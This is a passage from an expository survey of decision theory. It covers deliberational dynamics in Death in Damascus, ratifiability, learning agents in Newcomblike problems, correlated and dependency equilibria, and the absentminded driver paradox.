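Aleppo looks better at first, so he leans towards it. That makes him think Death is probably there, and he leans back. Each time, p ends up 60% as far from 0.4375 as it was before. If he adjusted p by more than an eighth of the difference, the swings would grow instead of shrinking. Armendt notes that in this kind of problem an agent who adjusts continuously, rather than in jumps, reaches the fixed point without swinging.

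The 4.5 is based on the man's chances of survival at the fixed point, holding fixed his beliefs about what the book might contain. These chances are 55% if he went to Aleppo and 45% if he stayed. He still expects to die, because he thinks there is a 90% chance that the book names whichever city he will in fact be in. These beliefs are consistent because his choice and the book's contents are still correlated.

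Paul's deliberation stops when his credence that he is a psychopath reaches 1/11, since 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × 100 = 0. With the numbers above, this happens when he gives himself about an 8.6% chance of pressing.

### Acting from a tie

At the fixed point the remaining acts have equal causal expected utility, so CDT gives no reason to prefer one of them. Defenders of CDT disagree about how much this matters. As Armendt reports, Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always at a fixed point, and that the step-by-step process only helps us see that there is one. Such a person performs a "mixed act", which for Arntzenius means acting while her credences about her own choice are those of the fixed point. Joyce holds that a rational agent must use all the relevant information she can get for free. This includes information about her own inclinations, so she isn't ready to choose until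 she can learn nothing new from them. She may then pick any of the tied acts.

Armendt thinks that CDT applies at every moment, whether or not the agent has reached a fixed point. Thinking takes time and effort, and someone who stops early can rationally do whatever looks best when she stops. He adds that once an agent recognises that her deliberation is heading for a tie, she can just pick an option and skip the calculation, which is hard in asymmetric problems.

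This advice is fairly easy to accept in Damascus, where the man has no better plan, but harder to accept in Paul's case. If Paul picks pressing, and his pick is as informative as other people's, there is a 95% chance that pressing will kill him. A causal theorist can question whether Paul could learn anything about his character from an arbitrary pick. But if he couldn't, the correlation that created the problem doesn't apply to him.

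The blog post *Dicing with death* makes the related point that if deliberation ends in exact indecision, something else must break the tie. It discusses a version of Damascus in which the man may also toss a coin. Suppose that the journey is free again, that he can pay 1 to let a coin choose the city, and that Death can't predict how it lands. The coin gives him a 50% chance of survival whatever is in the book, so it is worth 5 − 1 = 4. U(Aleppo) and U(Damascus) always add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, and CDT never recommends paying. According to EDT, the coin is worth 4 and either city chosen directly is worth 1, so he should pay. The causal theorist can say that one of the cities offers at least an even chance for free, but if the man chooses directly, he will probably choose the city in the book.

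If the coin is free, CDT permits tossing it. Armendt credits William Harper with observing that a 50–50 mixture of the two cities is ratifiable. Given that the man will toss the coin, the book is equally likely to name either city, so all three options are worth 5. Paul Weirich imagined a version in which, if the man randomises, Death knows it, drops his appointment and goes to wherever the man is. Tossing the coin is then worth 0 and is no longer ratifiable. This version could be called far-fetched, but Armendt also warns that solving a problem with an added option isn't the same as solving the original one.

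Schwarz objects that indecision itself can be harmful. Suppose that Death is right only 60% of the time, but that his sister will kill the man if he ends up unsure what he will do. If he commits firmly to one city, he has a 40% chance of surviving, while deliberating to the fixed point gets him killed. It seems that he should commit to a city even though neither choice is ratifiable. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) likewise holds, for its own version of the Damascus problem, that a choice can be rational without being ratifiable. Cases like these suggest that ratifiability is at most one consideration among others, since an agent must sometimes act when no ratifiable act is available.

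### Problems with several fixed points

Other problems have too many stable choices. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and has arranged a reward for it. The first act pays 1 if the demon predicted it, the second pays 2 if he predicted it, and an act he did not predict pays nothing. The agent is certain that the demon predicted correctly.

Both acts are ratifiable. If she decides on the first, she is certain to get 1 from it and would get 0 from the second. If she decides on the second, she is certain to get 2 and would get 0 from the first. EDT compares 1 with 2 and recommends the second act. CDT's recommendation depends on her initial credence x that she will choose the second act. U(first) = 1 − x and U(second) = 2x, which are equal when x = 1/3. If she starts above 1/3, she becomes more confident that she will choose the second act.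 Skyrms has her start at 0.1, where the first act is worth 0.9 and the second 0.2, so she becomes more and more confident that she will choose the first act and ends up with 1 instead of 2.

Jeffrey's test can't help her, since the first act passes it. One could add a rule to choose the ratifiable act with the highest evidential value, but a causal theorist would need a reason for it, because an agent who starts at 0.1 would then have to choose an act she currently thinks has worse effects.

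Skyrms uses this case to argue that EDT and CDT do not always agree by the end of deliberation. Since the agent is certain of the demon's accuracy, V stays at 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. If she ends up certain of the first act, its causal value is 1 and the second act's is 0, so the theories still rank the acts differently. They could agree only if she came to doubt the demon, but raising a probability from zero without new evidence would expose her to a Dutch book. He concludes that if the probabilities of the states given each act change continuously during deliberation, no coherent model of deliberation makes the theories agree from every starting point.

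### What a learner can settle on

An agent might also learn what its acts are worth by trying them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep an estimate of each act's reward and increasingly take the acts with the highest estimates. In the problems it considers, rewards depend on both the act and the agent's policy, which may randomise. For example, careful driving may be the better choice for a self-driving car on any given day, but other drivers cut in front of these cars once they know the cars are careful.

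In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability x, then taking one box gives a reward of 10 with probability x and 0 otherwise, and taking both boxes adds 5 in either case. The best policy is to always take one box, which gives a reward of 10 every time. But for any given x, taking both boxes gives an expected reward 5 higher than taking one, and an agent that keeps trying both acts will learn this.

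Bell and colleagues prove that if the agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, meaning that every act the agent still takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. The theorem assumes that the agent eventually takes only the acts with the highest estimated rewards, and that these estimates become accurate if the policy converges. If the policy converged while still giving some probability to an inferior act, the estimates would come to show that the act was inferior and the agent would drop it, which contradicts the convergence. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent can therefore converge only to taking both boxes, and it then earns 5 each time.

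The theorem doesn't mean that learning from experience always favours CDT, because the result depends on the set-up in two ways. First, an agent that stops experimenting can go on taking one box forever and never learn that taking both would pay more. Second, if the predictor forecasts each individual act with 90% accuracy, as in the usual version, the average reward depends only on the act. The kind of agent the theorem covers would then learn that taking one box pays more, and would settle on that.

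Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions between states vary continuously with the policy. But the agent may never reach it. In Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An "epsilon-greedy" agent takes whichever act currently has the higher estimate, except for a small and shrinking share of random trials. It never gives the two cities equal probability, so its policy can't converge.

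A "softmax" agent, whose probabilities change smoothly with its estimates, can do better. The researchers tested it on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability y, its expected reward is 10y in Damascus and 10 − 5y in Aleppo, and these are equal when y = 2/3. In simulations the agent reliably learned to go to Aleppo with this probability, provided it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

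Even softmax agents can fail to converge to a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts, in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each a third of the time. Close to that policy, an act yields more reward if the agent takes it more often, so any small imbalance grows. They prove that a softmax agent's policy almost surely never converges in this problem. Their simulations suggest the same for rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, if the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, though they couldn't prove it.

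All these agents attach values to acts. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on agents that instead attach values to whole policies and end up with the policy that has the highest evidential value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent alternative, an agent that considers a set of possible models of its environment and maximises its expected reward under the worst of them. In a small proof of concept, this agent found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem.

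## What each theory implies in games between separate players

In Death in Damascus, the man reasons about a predictor whose goals are irrelevant. In a game, each player is uncertain what the others will do, and they are reasoning about her in turn. A solution concept specifies which combinations of acts, or of probabilities over acts, are consistent with every player choosing well. CDT and EDT lead to different solution concepts because they disagree about what a player should suppose about the others when she considers changing her act.

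A follower of CDT holds the other player's act fixed and chooses a best reply, an act with the highest expected utility given her beliefs about what the other will do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, because defecting dominates cooperating.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, asked why anyone should expect players to reach a Nash equilibrium. Each player does their part only if they believe the other will too, which sounds circular. Nash equilibrium makes sense if each player already knows the others' strategies, but that is a strong assumption. Aumann started instead from players who have beliefs about each other and maximise expected utility.

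### Correlated equilibrium

His example is Chicken, in which each of two players can yield or dare. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other yields | Other dares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the other player yields with probability y, yielding is worth 2 + 4y and daring is worth 7y, so yielding is better when y is below 2/3. There are three Nash equilibria. In two, one player yields and the other dares. In the third, each player independently yields with probability 2/3 and gets about 4.67 on average.

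Now suppose that a mediator draws one of the first three cells (both yield, only the first yields, only the second yields) with probability 1/3 each, and privately tells each player only her own part. If the other player obeys, she can reason as follows:

- If she hears "yield", the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare". Yielding gives her (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and daring gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.
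- If she hears "dare", the other must have heard "yield". Daring gives her 7, and yielding gives 6.

So neither player gains by disobeying. Each averages 5, which no lottery over the three Nash equilibria could give to both.

In general, a joint probability distribution over the players' acts is a correlated equilibrium if, for every act a that it might recommend to a player and every alternative a′,

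Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a) × u(a′, b)

Here b ranges over the other player's acts. The weights are the same on both sides because switching from a to a′ changes her payoffs but not her information about the other player. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, with P(b | a) equal to P(b).

Correlation of this kind doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. In Aumann's version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If the players used a shared coin toss to decide which of them defects, each would average 3, but the one assigned to cooperate would get 0 and could get 1 by defecting. Defecting is better whatever a player knows about the other, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium as well as the only Nash equilibrium.

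### Ratifiability for every player at once

The right side of Aumann's condition is the quantity U(a′ | a) from the test of ratifiability, with the other player's acts as the dependency hypotheses. A distribution is therefore a correlated equilibrium exactly when every act that a player might choose under it is ratifiable for that player. For the Chicken example the test gives:

| Decision | Value of yielding, given the decision | Value of daring, given the decision |
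| --- | --- | --- |
| Yield | 4 | 3.5 |
| Dare | 6 | 7 |

Skyrms points out that ratifiability plays a key role in Aumann's main theorem, although Aumann didn't isolate the concept and wasn't in touch with the philosophers who were discussing it. The theorem requires no mediator. Suppose the players start from the same probabilities, then receive any private information, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected utility given that information. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Then the distribution of their acts is a correlated equilibrium.

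To see the proof, suppose a player in Chicken would think the other player yields with probability 0.6 after one piece of news and 0.3 after another. She yields in both cases, since both probabilities are below 2/3. Someone who knows only that she received one of these two pieces of news and yielded must assign a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 to the other player yielding, so yielding is still the better act. In general, an act that is best given each piece of information that leads her to choose it is also best given only that she chose it, which makes it ratifiable.

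Skyrms uses this to order the main equilibrium concepts by what the players know. If each player is certain that she will choose a ratifiable act, they are at a *subjective* correlated equilibrium, in which each may have her own probabilities. If they also have the same probabilities, they are at an ordinary correlated equilibrium. If each also already knows what she will do, they are at a Nash equilibrium. The argument requires as much self-knowledge of each player as his lemma required of a single agent.

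Other definitions of ratifiability refer to what *would* happen if the player chose differently. Skyrms reports that William Harper's definition is equivalent to his own on a reasonable reading of its counterfactual. Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, derives the same formal structure directly from a theory of counterfactual beliefs, and finds that Bayesian and causal decision theory coincide under certain restrictions on those beliefs. So the link with correlated equilibrium depends on what a player supposes would happen if she switched. A player who has decided to yield and then considers daring must suppose that the other player would still act the same way.

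### Where a correlated equilibrium's correlation comes from

Few games have a mediator, so a critic can ask why the players' acts should be correlated. Aumann answers that people share sources of information. For example, a player may know that two others went to the same business school but not know what the school teaches. She can then expect them to act alike, even if they never communicate and she has no idea what they will do.

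Aumann also considers how a player's own choice could help her guess what others will do. He calls the puzzle illusory because she is really conditioning on the information that led to her choice, not on the choice itself. This is close to the tickle defence, with the mediator's message in place of Susan's urge to smoke. Once a player in Chicken has heard "yield", her act gives her no further evidence about what the other player heard, so she compares 4 with 3.5 under EDT, just as she does under CDT. Followers of both theories can therefore accept a correlated equilibrium when the correlation comes entirely from signals that the players have observed.

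The assumption that players start from the same probabilities is harder to defend. Aumann argues that differences in probability should come from differences in information, but he admits that this goes beyond the Bayesian approach. Without the assumption, his theorem gives only subjective correlated equilibrium, which excludes very little. He describes a zero-sum game whose only correlated equilibrium gives one player 1 and the other −1. If the players may start from different probabilities, the game has a subjective equilibrium in which each expects to win 3. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, start from common knowledge of rationality and arrive at a refinement of subjective correlated equilibrium.

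Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, objects to comparing a player's options while holding the other players' strategies fixed. He argues that while one player is still choosing, the others haven't finished choosing either. If players know each other's strategies, each may respond to what the other would do. Frahm adds functions that describe what a player conjectures about the others' responses, and in his model rational players may either cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma. He concludes that correlated equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. A causal theorist can reply that two people in separate rooms don't respond to each other, whether or not either has finished thinking, and that if one did respond to the other's choice, they would be playing a different game.

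### Dependency equilibrium

EDT changes the weights along with the act. Wolfgang Spohn's equilibrium concept does the same, although he arrived at it while looking for a way to make cooperation rational in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, first states it as follows. A joint distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for every act a that a player chooses with positive probability and every alternative a′,

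Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

This differs from Aumann's condition only in that the weights on the right use a′ instead of a. In the earlier notation, the condition is V(a) ≥ V(a′), so all the acts that a player might choose have the same evidential value, and no other act has a higher one.

The mediator's distribution for Chicken fails this test if the players haven't yet heard their messages. The evidential value is 4 for yielding and 7 for daring, as shown on the diagonal of the earlier table. Daring has the higher value because it is evidence that the other player yields.

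In the prisoner's dilemma, let mutual cooperation pay 2 each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the player who cooperated gets 0. Suppose the players' joint probabilities are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Defect | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Given that a player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 3/4, so V(cooperate) = 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. Given that the player defects, the other cooperates with probability 1/4, so V(defect) = 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. The values are equal, so this is a dependency equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who has decided to cooperate would do better by defecting if the other's act stayed the same.

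This example belongs to a family of symmetric equilibria. For every x from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability x and has an expected payoff of 1 + x. Both players always defect at x = 0 and always cooperate at x = 1. When x is strictly between 0 and 1, the two acts must have the same expected value, so the probability that the other player cooperates must be exactly 1/2 higher given that a player cooperates than given that she defects. If the difference were smaller, a follower of EDT would defect, and if it were larger, she would cooperate.

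Mutual cooperation raises a technical problem, because defection then has probability zero and P(b | defect) is undefined. Spohn's official definition avoids this by approaching the distribution through others in which every combination has positive probability, and comparing the values in the limit. For example:

| Chance that both defect | Chance of each lopsided outcome | V(cooperate) | V(defect) |
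| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.9998 | 1.02 |
| Limit: 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Defection becomes ever rarer in this sequence, but when one player defects, the other almost always does too. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium in games with two players and two acts each, and notes that this result would fail if the definition did not use limits.

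### How much the concept admits

The limits leave a lot of freedom. In a later paper with the same main title, *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove that any combination of acts that is at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. A player who considers departing from the better combination takes her departure as evidence that everyone has fallen back on the worse equilibrium. This belief deters her as a threat would, although nobody has made one. Since the players never depart in equilibrium, nothing that happens there could show that the belief was wrong.

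The same paper proves that no player can expect less than her *security level*, the most that she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma above that is 1, so an outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects doesn't qualify. A milder form of exploitation still qualifies. Suppose three outcomes have probability 1/3 each: Ann and Bob both cooperate, both defect, or only Ann defects. Then each of Ann's acts has a conditional value of 2, and each of Bob's has a conditional value of 1.

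Some of the other equilibria are bad for everyone. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if they both choose "high", 1 each if they both choose "low", and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing differently is a dependency equilibrium, because each player then expects a payoff of 0 from either act. CDT rules this out, because a player who is sure that the other will choose "high" should also choose "high".

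Dependency equilibria also allow for reliable predictors. If we suppose that Death wants to be where the man is, Death in Damascus becomes a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Spohn reports that the only correlated equilibrium of matching pennies gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, so Death could do no better than guess. If Death is instead right 90% of the time about either city, the result is a dependency equilibrium, because neither player expects to do better in one city than in the other.

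So EDT often predicts little about a game until we add assumptions about which correlations the players believe in. Spohn and colleagues observe that players would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and both choose "high" in Hi-Lo if they also insisted on an outcome that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone. The researchers don't argue that rationality requires this. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) examines equilibrium concepts that lie between Nash and dependency equilibrium and allow only certain patterns of dependence. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends dependency equilibrium to games in which players have private information about themselves.

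### A player's own act as evidence about another's

Spohn put the idea aside for many years because he doubted that it made sense. If Bob's choice depends on Ann's and Ann's depends on Bob's, the players seem to believe in a causal loop. He replies that two things can be correlated because of a common cause. Spohn and colleagues mention the two criminals of the original story, who had many chances to develop connected ways of thinking during their long career of joint crimes, before the police put them in separate cells.

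This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that a prisoner should base her choice on the correlation. The smoking lesion is also a common cause, and hardly anyone thinks that Susan should give up smoking because of it. An evidentialist can distinguish the cases only if the prisoner's act is still evidence about the other prisoner's act, given what she knows about her own mind. If both prisoners would cooperate out of a loyalty that each can feel, then a prisoner who has noticed her own loyalty already has the evidence about the other that cooperating would provide, and EDT recommends that she defect.

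Spohn and colleagues try to block this step. In their model, each player's state of mind determines what it is rational for her to do, and a joint distribution describes how the players' states of mind are related. They grant that a player is aware of her own state but deny that this gives her information in the ordinary sense. They ask whether she could be content with her part in the joint distribution, meaning that no other state of mind would be associated with a higher expected payoff. That seems a reasonable way to judge which state of mind is good to have, but the prisoner has to decide what to do in the state of mind she is already in.

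Another argument for cooperation appeals to symmetry. Two players in the same situation will act in the same way, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. Spohn accepts the conclusion but finds the argument insufficient. Two players who both defect also act alike, so symmetry alone doesn't explain why cooperating is rational, and the argument is hard to apply when the players' situations differ.

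He adds that the players remain free to break the connection between them, in which case they defect. A causal theorist will ask why a player who can do so, and who expects the other to cooperate, should accept 2 when she could get 3. The evidentialist answers that if she finds herself breaking the connection, she should expect the other player to be breaking it too.

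## The absentminded driver

A prisoner can doubt that her choice is strong evidence of the other prisoner's, since he is a different person. Someone who faces the same choice twice, and has forgotten the first time by the second, has much less reason for such doubt. Piccione and Rubinstein made this kind of problem famous with the example of a driver who sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip home.

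An absentminded driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two junctions look the same to him, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all of this in advance.

```
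first junction --- drive on --- second junction --- drive on : motel, 1
      |                               |
      +--- exit : 0                   +--- exit : home, 4
```

Suppose first that he can't randomise. "Always exit" gets him 0 and "always drive on" gets him 1, so in the bar he plans to drive on. When he reaches a junction, it is equally likely to be either one, since his plan takes him through both. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by driving on. He therefore wants to drop his plan, even though his tastes haven't changed and he knew all along that he would reach a junction. But if he infers that he would have exited at the first junction too, he must be at the first junction now, and he should drive on after all.

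### The plan and the second thoughts

Randomising helps him, but the conflict remains. Let p be the probability that he drives on at a junction, with a fresh draw each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so in the bar the policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this is 4 − 6p, so the best policy is p = 2/3, and it is worth 4/3. (Tossing a fair coin at each junction would be worth 1.25.)

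At a junction, he needs a belief about where he is. Let a be his credence that this is the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein derive it from long-run frequencies. With p = 2/3, he passes the first junction on every trip and reaches the second on two trips in three, so the first accounts for 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of all his visits to junctions. Now he considers adopting a new p for the rest of the trip. If he is at the first junction, the whole trip is still ahead, and the new p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Overall it is worth

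a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

For a given a, this expected payoff is highest at p = (7a − 3)/(6a), or at 0 if that is negative. With a = 3/5, the best p is 1/3. He values switching to 1/3 at 1.8 and keeping to the plan at 1.6, so he wants to switch. In the bar, he would have valued p = 1/3 at only 1. The original plan maximizes the formula only if a = 1, meaning he is certain he hasn't passed a junction yet. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable.

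He can't settle on 1/3 either. A driver who follows that policy reaches the second junction on only a third of his trips, so a rises to 3/4 and the formula gives p = 1/2. Repeating this gives 5/12, then 11/24, and the answers converge to 4/9. At p = 4/9 his belief is a = 9/13, and the formula returns 4/9. This is the only self-consistent answer, and its expected payoff, calculated in the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19.

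Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy *time consistent* if, at every information set the agent actually reaches, no other policy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff. Under perfect recall, a policy is time consistent exactly when it is ex ante optimal. In the driver's problem, the only optimal policy is to continue with probability 2/3, but the only time-consistent policy is to continue with probability 4/9.

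### A fixed belief and a varying act

We can find the faulty step by counting trips. Take 900 trips under each policy:

| | p = 2/3 | p = 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits to the first junction | 900 | 900 |
| Visits to the second junction | 600 | 300 |
| Trips that end at home | 200 | 200 |
| Trips that end at the motel | 400 | 100 |
| Average payoff per trip | 4/3 | 1 |

In calculating that p = 1/3 is worth 1.8, the driver gives the second junction a weight of 2/5, based on the 600 visits to it in the first column. But a driver who switched to 1/3 at every junction would reach the second junction only 300 times. The calculation changes what he does at both junctions while holding fixed a belief that depends on what he does at the first.

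This calculation would be right for a driver who gets a single unexpected chance, on a randomly chosen visit, to reset his policy for the rest of the trip. He would have followed the old policy until then, so 3/5 would be the right belief, and resetting p to 1/3 would be an improvement. But the absentminded driver gets the same chance at every junction, and if he takes it now, he would also have taken it at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a related diagnosis at the end of their paper. Savage's decision theory requires a state to be independent of the agent's act, but whether the driver is ever at the second junction depends on what he did at the first.

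There is a separate oddity even if the driver never considers changing his plan. He values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 at a junction, under the same policy. In one of the replies to the original paper, Grove and Halpern pointed out that he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while in the bar, but would refuse it at a junction he was certain to reach. The value rises because at a junction he averages over visits to junctions rather than over trips. Trips that end at home or at the motel include two visits and the disastrous ones include only one, so the better trips get double weight.

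Absentmindedness can change an agent's probabilities without any new information, even when the agent has nothing to choose. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) illustrates this with a passenger in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each of two junctions. Before the trip, the passenger's credence that the car will pass both exits is 1/4. At a junction she can't identify, with beliefs based on frequencies, it is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Whether her credence *should* change in this way depends on the rule for self-locating belief, and Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a rule that counts each trip only once.

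### Changing only the present act

One repair is to stop varying the act at both junctions. In what Piccione and Rubinstein call the modified multiself approach, the driver treats himself at the other junction as a "twin" whose policy he takes as given. He asks only whether to exit or drive on here. If the twin drives on with probability 2/3 and a = 3/5, then:

- Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
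- Driving on now is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Neither act is better, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other policy has this property:

| Policy p | Credence in the first junction | Exit now | Drive on now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 1.23 | 2.15 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

His reasoning at a junction agrees with the plan from the bar because both depend on the same quantity, 4 − 6p. Driving on instead of exiting at the first junction, which he always reaches, raises his expected payoff by 4 − 3p. Driving on at the second, which he reaches with probability p, lowers it by 3. The sum, weighted by these probabilities, is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, the slope he set to zero in the bar. So at the best policy, the gains and losses from changing one act balance if he weights the junctions by how often he visits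 them. If he counted each trip once instead, his credence in the first junction would be 2/3, and driving on would look better than exiting by 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove for decision problems in general that every ex ante optimal policy passes the modified multiself test when beliefs follow frequencies.

This is causal reasoning because the driver holds his policy at the other junction fixed, just as the patient with the pills holds her other visit fixed under CDT.

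Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that this is the only correct analysis, and that there is no paradox once we distinguish the planning stage from the action stage. They rely on two claims about a driver at a junction. He can decide only what to do at that junction, not at the other, "where he isn't". He also knows that whatever reasoning holds at one junction must hold at the other. The first claim rules out the formula that led to 1/3. The second requires the same answer at both junctions, so he can't expect to exit at this one but drive on at the other.

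The economist Itzhak Gilboa thought that two decision points on the same path should never be in one information set. He therefore replaced the driver with two agents who share the driver's payoffs, are equally likely to act first, and each take the other's behaviour as given. According to Deck and Sarangi, Bart Lipman showed that this model is equivalent to the one Aumann, Hart and Perry defend, because the calculations are the same. The only symmetric equilibrium of the two-agent game is p = 2/3.

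But the game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always drives on. They get home whenever the one who drives on acts first, so their average payoff is 2, more than any policy can give the driver. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) object that Gilboa's game fits neither the physical situation nor any reasonable way for the driver to see it. The extra equilibrium supports their objection, since a driver who can't tell the junctions apart can't plan to drive on at one and exit at the other.

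### What a forgetful agent can tell her later self

Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency lets an agent revise all her later acts at once. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, thinks this allows too much, even in problems without absentmindedness. In his example, a player can take 3 immediately or enter a game. If she enters, she sees a fair coin land and can then leave with 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets how the coin landed and must choose left or right. Left pays 5 after heads, right pays 6 after tails, and the wrong choice pays nothing.

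Her best plan is to enter, leave if she sees heads, and go on and choose right if she sees tails, which gives her (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average. The plan isn't time consistent by Piccione and Rubinstein's test, since a player who has just seen heads would rather go on and choose left to get 5 instead of 2. Battigalli asks how she could carry out this change of plan. When she has to choose, she will have no way of knowing that she changed the plan, so she will infer that the coin landed tails, choose right and get nothing.

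He therefore allows a more limited revision. The agent may change her present act, and also her behaviour at information sets that the original plan would never have reached, because if she arrived at one, she would know that something had changed. Every optimal plan passes this test. The driver has only one information set, and he expects to reach it under any plan. He may therefore change only his present act, and p = 2/3 passes.

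Piccione and Rubinstein answer that an agent who can't pass on information may still be able to pass on an instruction. For example, an officer in the field might be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them when to fire. The decision tree doesn't show whether the player's situation allows her to leave herself such an instruction.

A policy can also pass these tests and still be a poor one. In Battigalli's example, the player could plan to go on and choose left if she sees heads, and leave if she sees tails. This gives her only 3.5 on average, but no permitted change improves it, because if she went on after tails, she would then choose left and get nothing. To do better, she would have to change her acts at several information sets together, just as two players who have both chosen "low" in Hi-Lo would have to switch together to reach "high". According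 to Piccione and Rubinstein's reply, Aumann and colleagues accept this kind of limitation and say that an absentminded driver can coordinate his acts only at the planning stage.

Joseph Halpern proposed keeping the test of time consistency but changing the driver's belief. His driver reconsiders the plan only the first time he reaches the information set, so he is certain that he is at the first junction (a = 1) and keeps the plan. One might defend this by arguing that the driver would make any change at the first opportunity, so if he wants to make one, he must be at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that he should then also draw inferences from *not* wanting to change the plan, and in that case he could be at the second.

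### The present choice as evidence

All these repairs keep the driver at 2/3, mostly on the assumption that his choice at one junction does not carry over to the other. Piccione and Rubinstein also describe the opposite assumption, that the driver expects to use the same rule he adopts now if he faces the junction again. Lipman offered an approach of this sort, which leads to p = 4/9.

Piccione and Rubinstein's reply defends the second assumption in evidential terms, though they don't use the labels "causal" and "evidential". Aumann and colleagues had said that a driver could control his act at another junction only through some mysterious psychic process. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what mysterious process would convince him that a change in his present act "is no evidence about future behavior", when he will face identical circumstances later.

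However, a driver who settles on 4/9 reasons only partly as an evidentialist. He treats his choice as evidence of what he will do at a later junction but not of what he did at an earlier one, since he holds his belief about where he is fixed as he compares policies. A thorough evidentialist would let that belief vary with the policy too. His best choice then depends on his rule for self-locating belief. If he weights each complete trip by its probability and counts it once, the value of adopting p at every junction is again 4p − 3p², and he keeps to 2/3. So the driver can reach the optimal policy by causal or evidential reasoning, with a different belief rule in each case. He misses it when he combines a belief suited to varying one act at a time with a choice that varies his act at every junction.

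The reply to the commentators includes a new version of the puzzle that is harder to dismiss as a slip. Suppose that at each junction the driver consults a computer program that tells him the rational probability of driving on. He can type Y to follow the advice, or N to replace the program with one that makes him drive on with some stated probability from then on. If the program's answer is 2/3, the alternative is 1/3, and he believes that he typed Y at any earlier junction, he does better by typing N, because his expected payoff is again 1.8 rather than 1.6. This is puzzling because it seems that a rational driver should always follow a program that computes rational behaviour. Only a program that answers 4/9 never gives him a reason to type N.

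In this case, typing N affects the later junction, so a causal theorist can't object that the driver is claiming control he doesn't have. She can still object to the assumption about the past, since a driver who types N now would presumably have typed N at an earlier junction for the same reason. Piccione and Rubinstein don't claim that the case vindicates 4/9, and they add that it is easy to devise a test that 4/9 fails.

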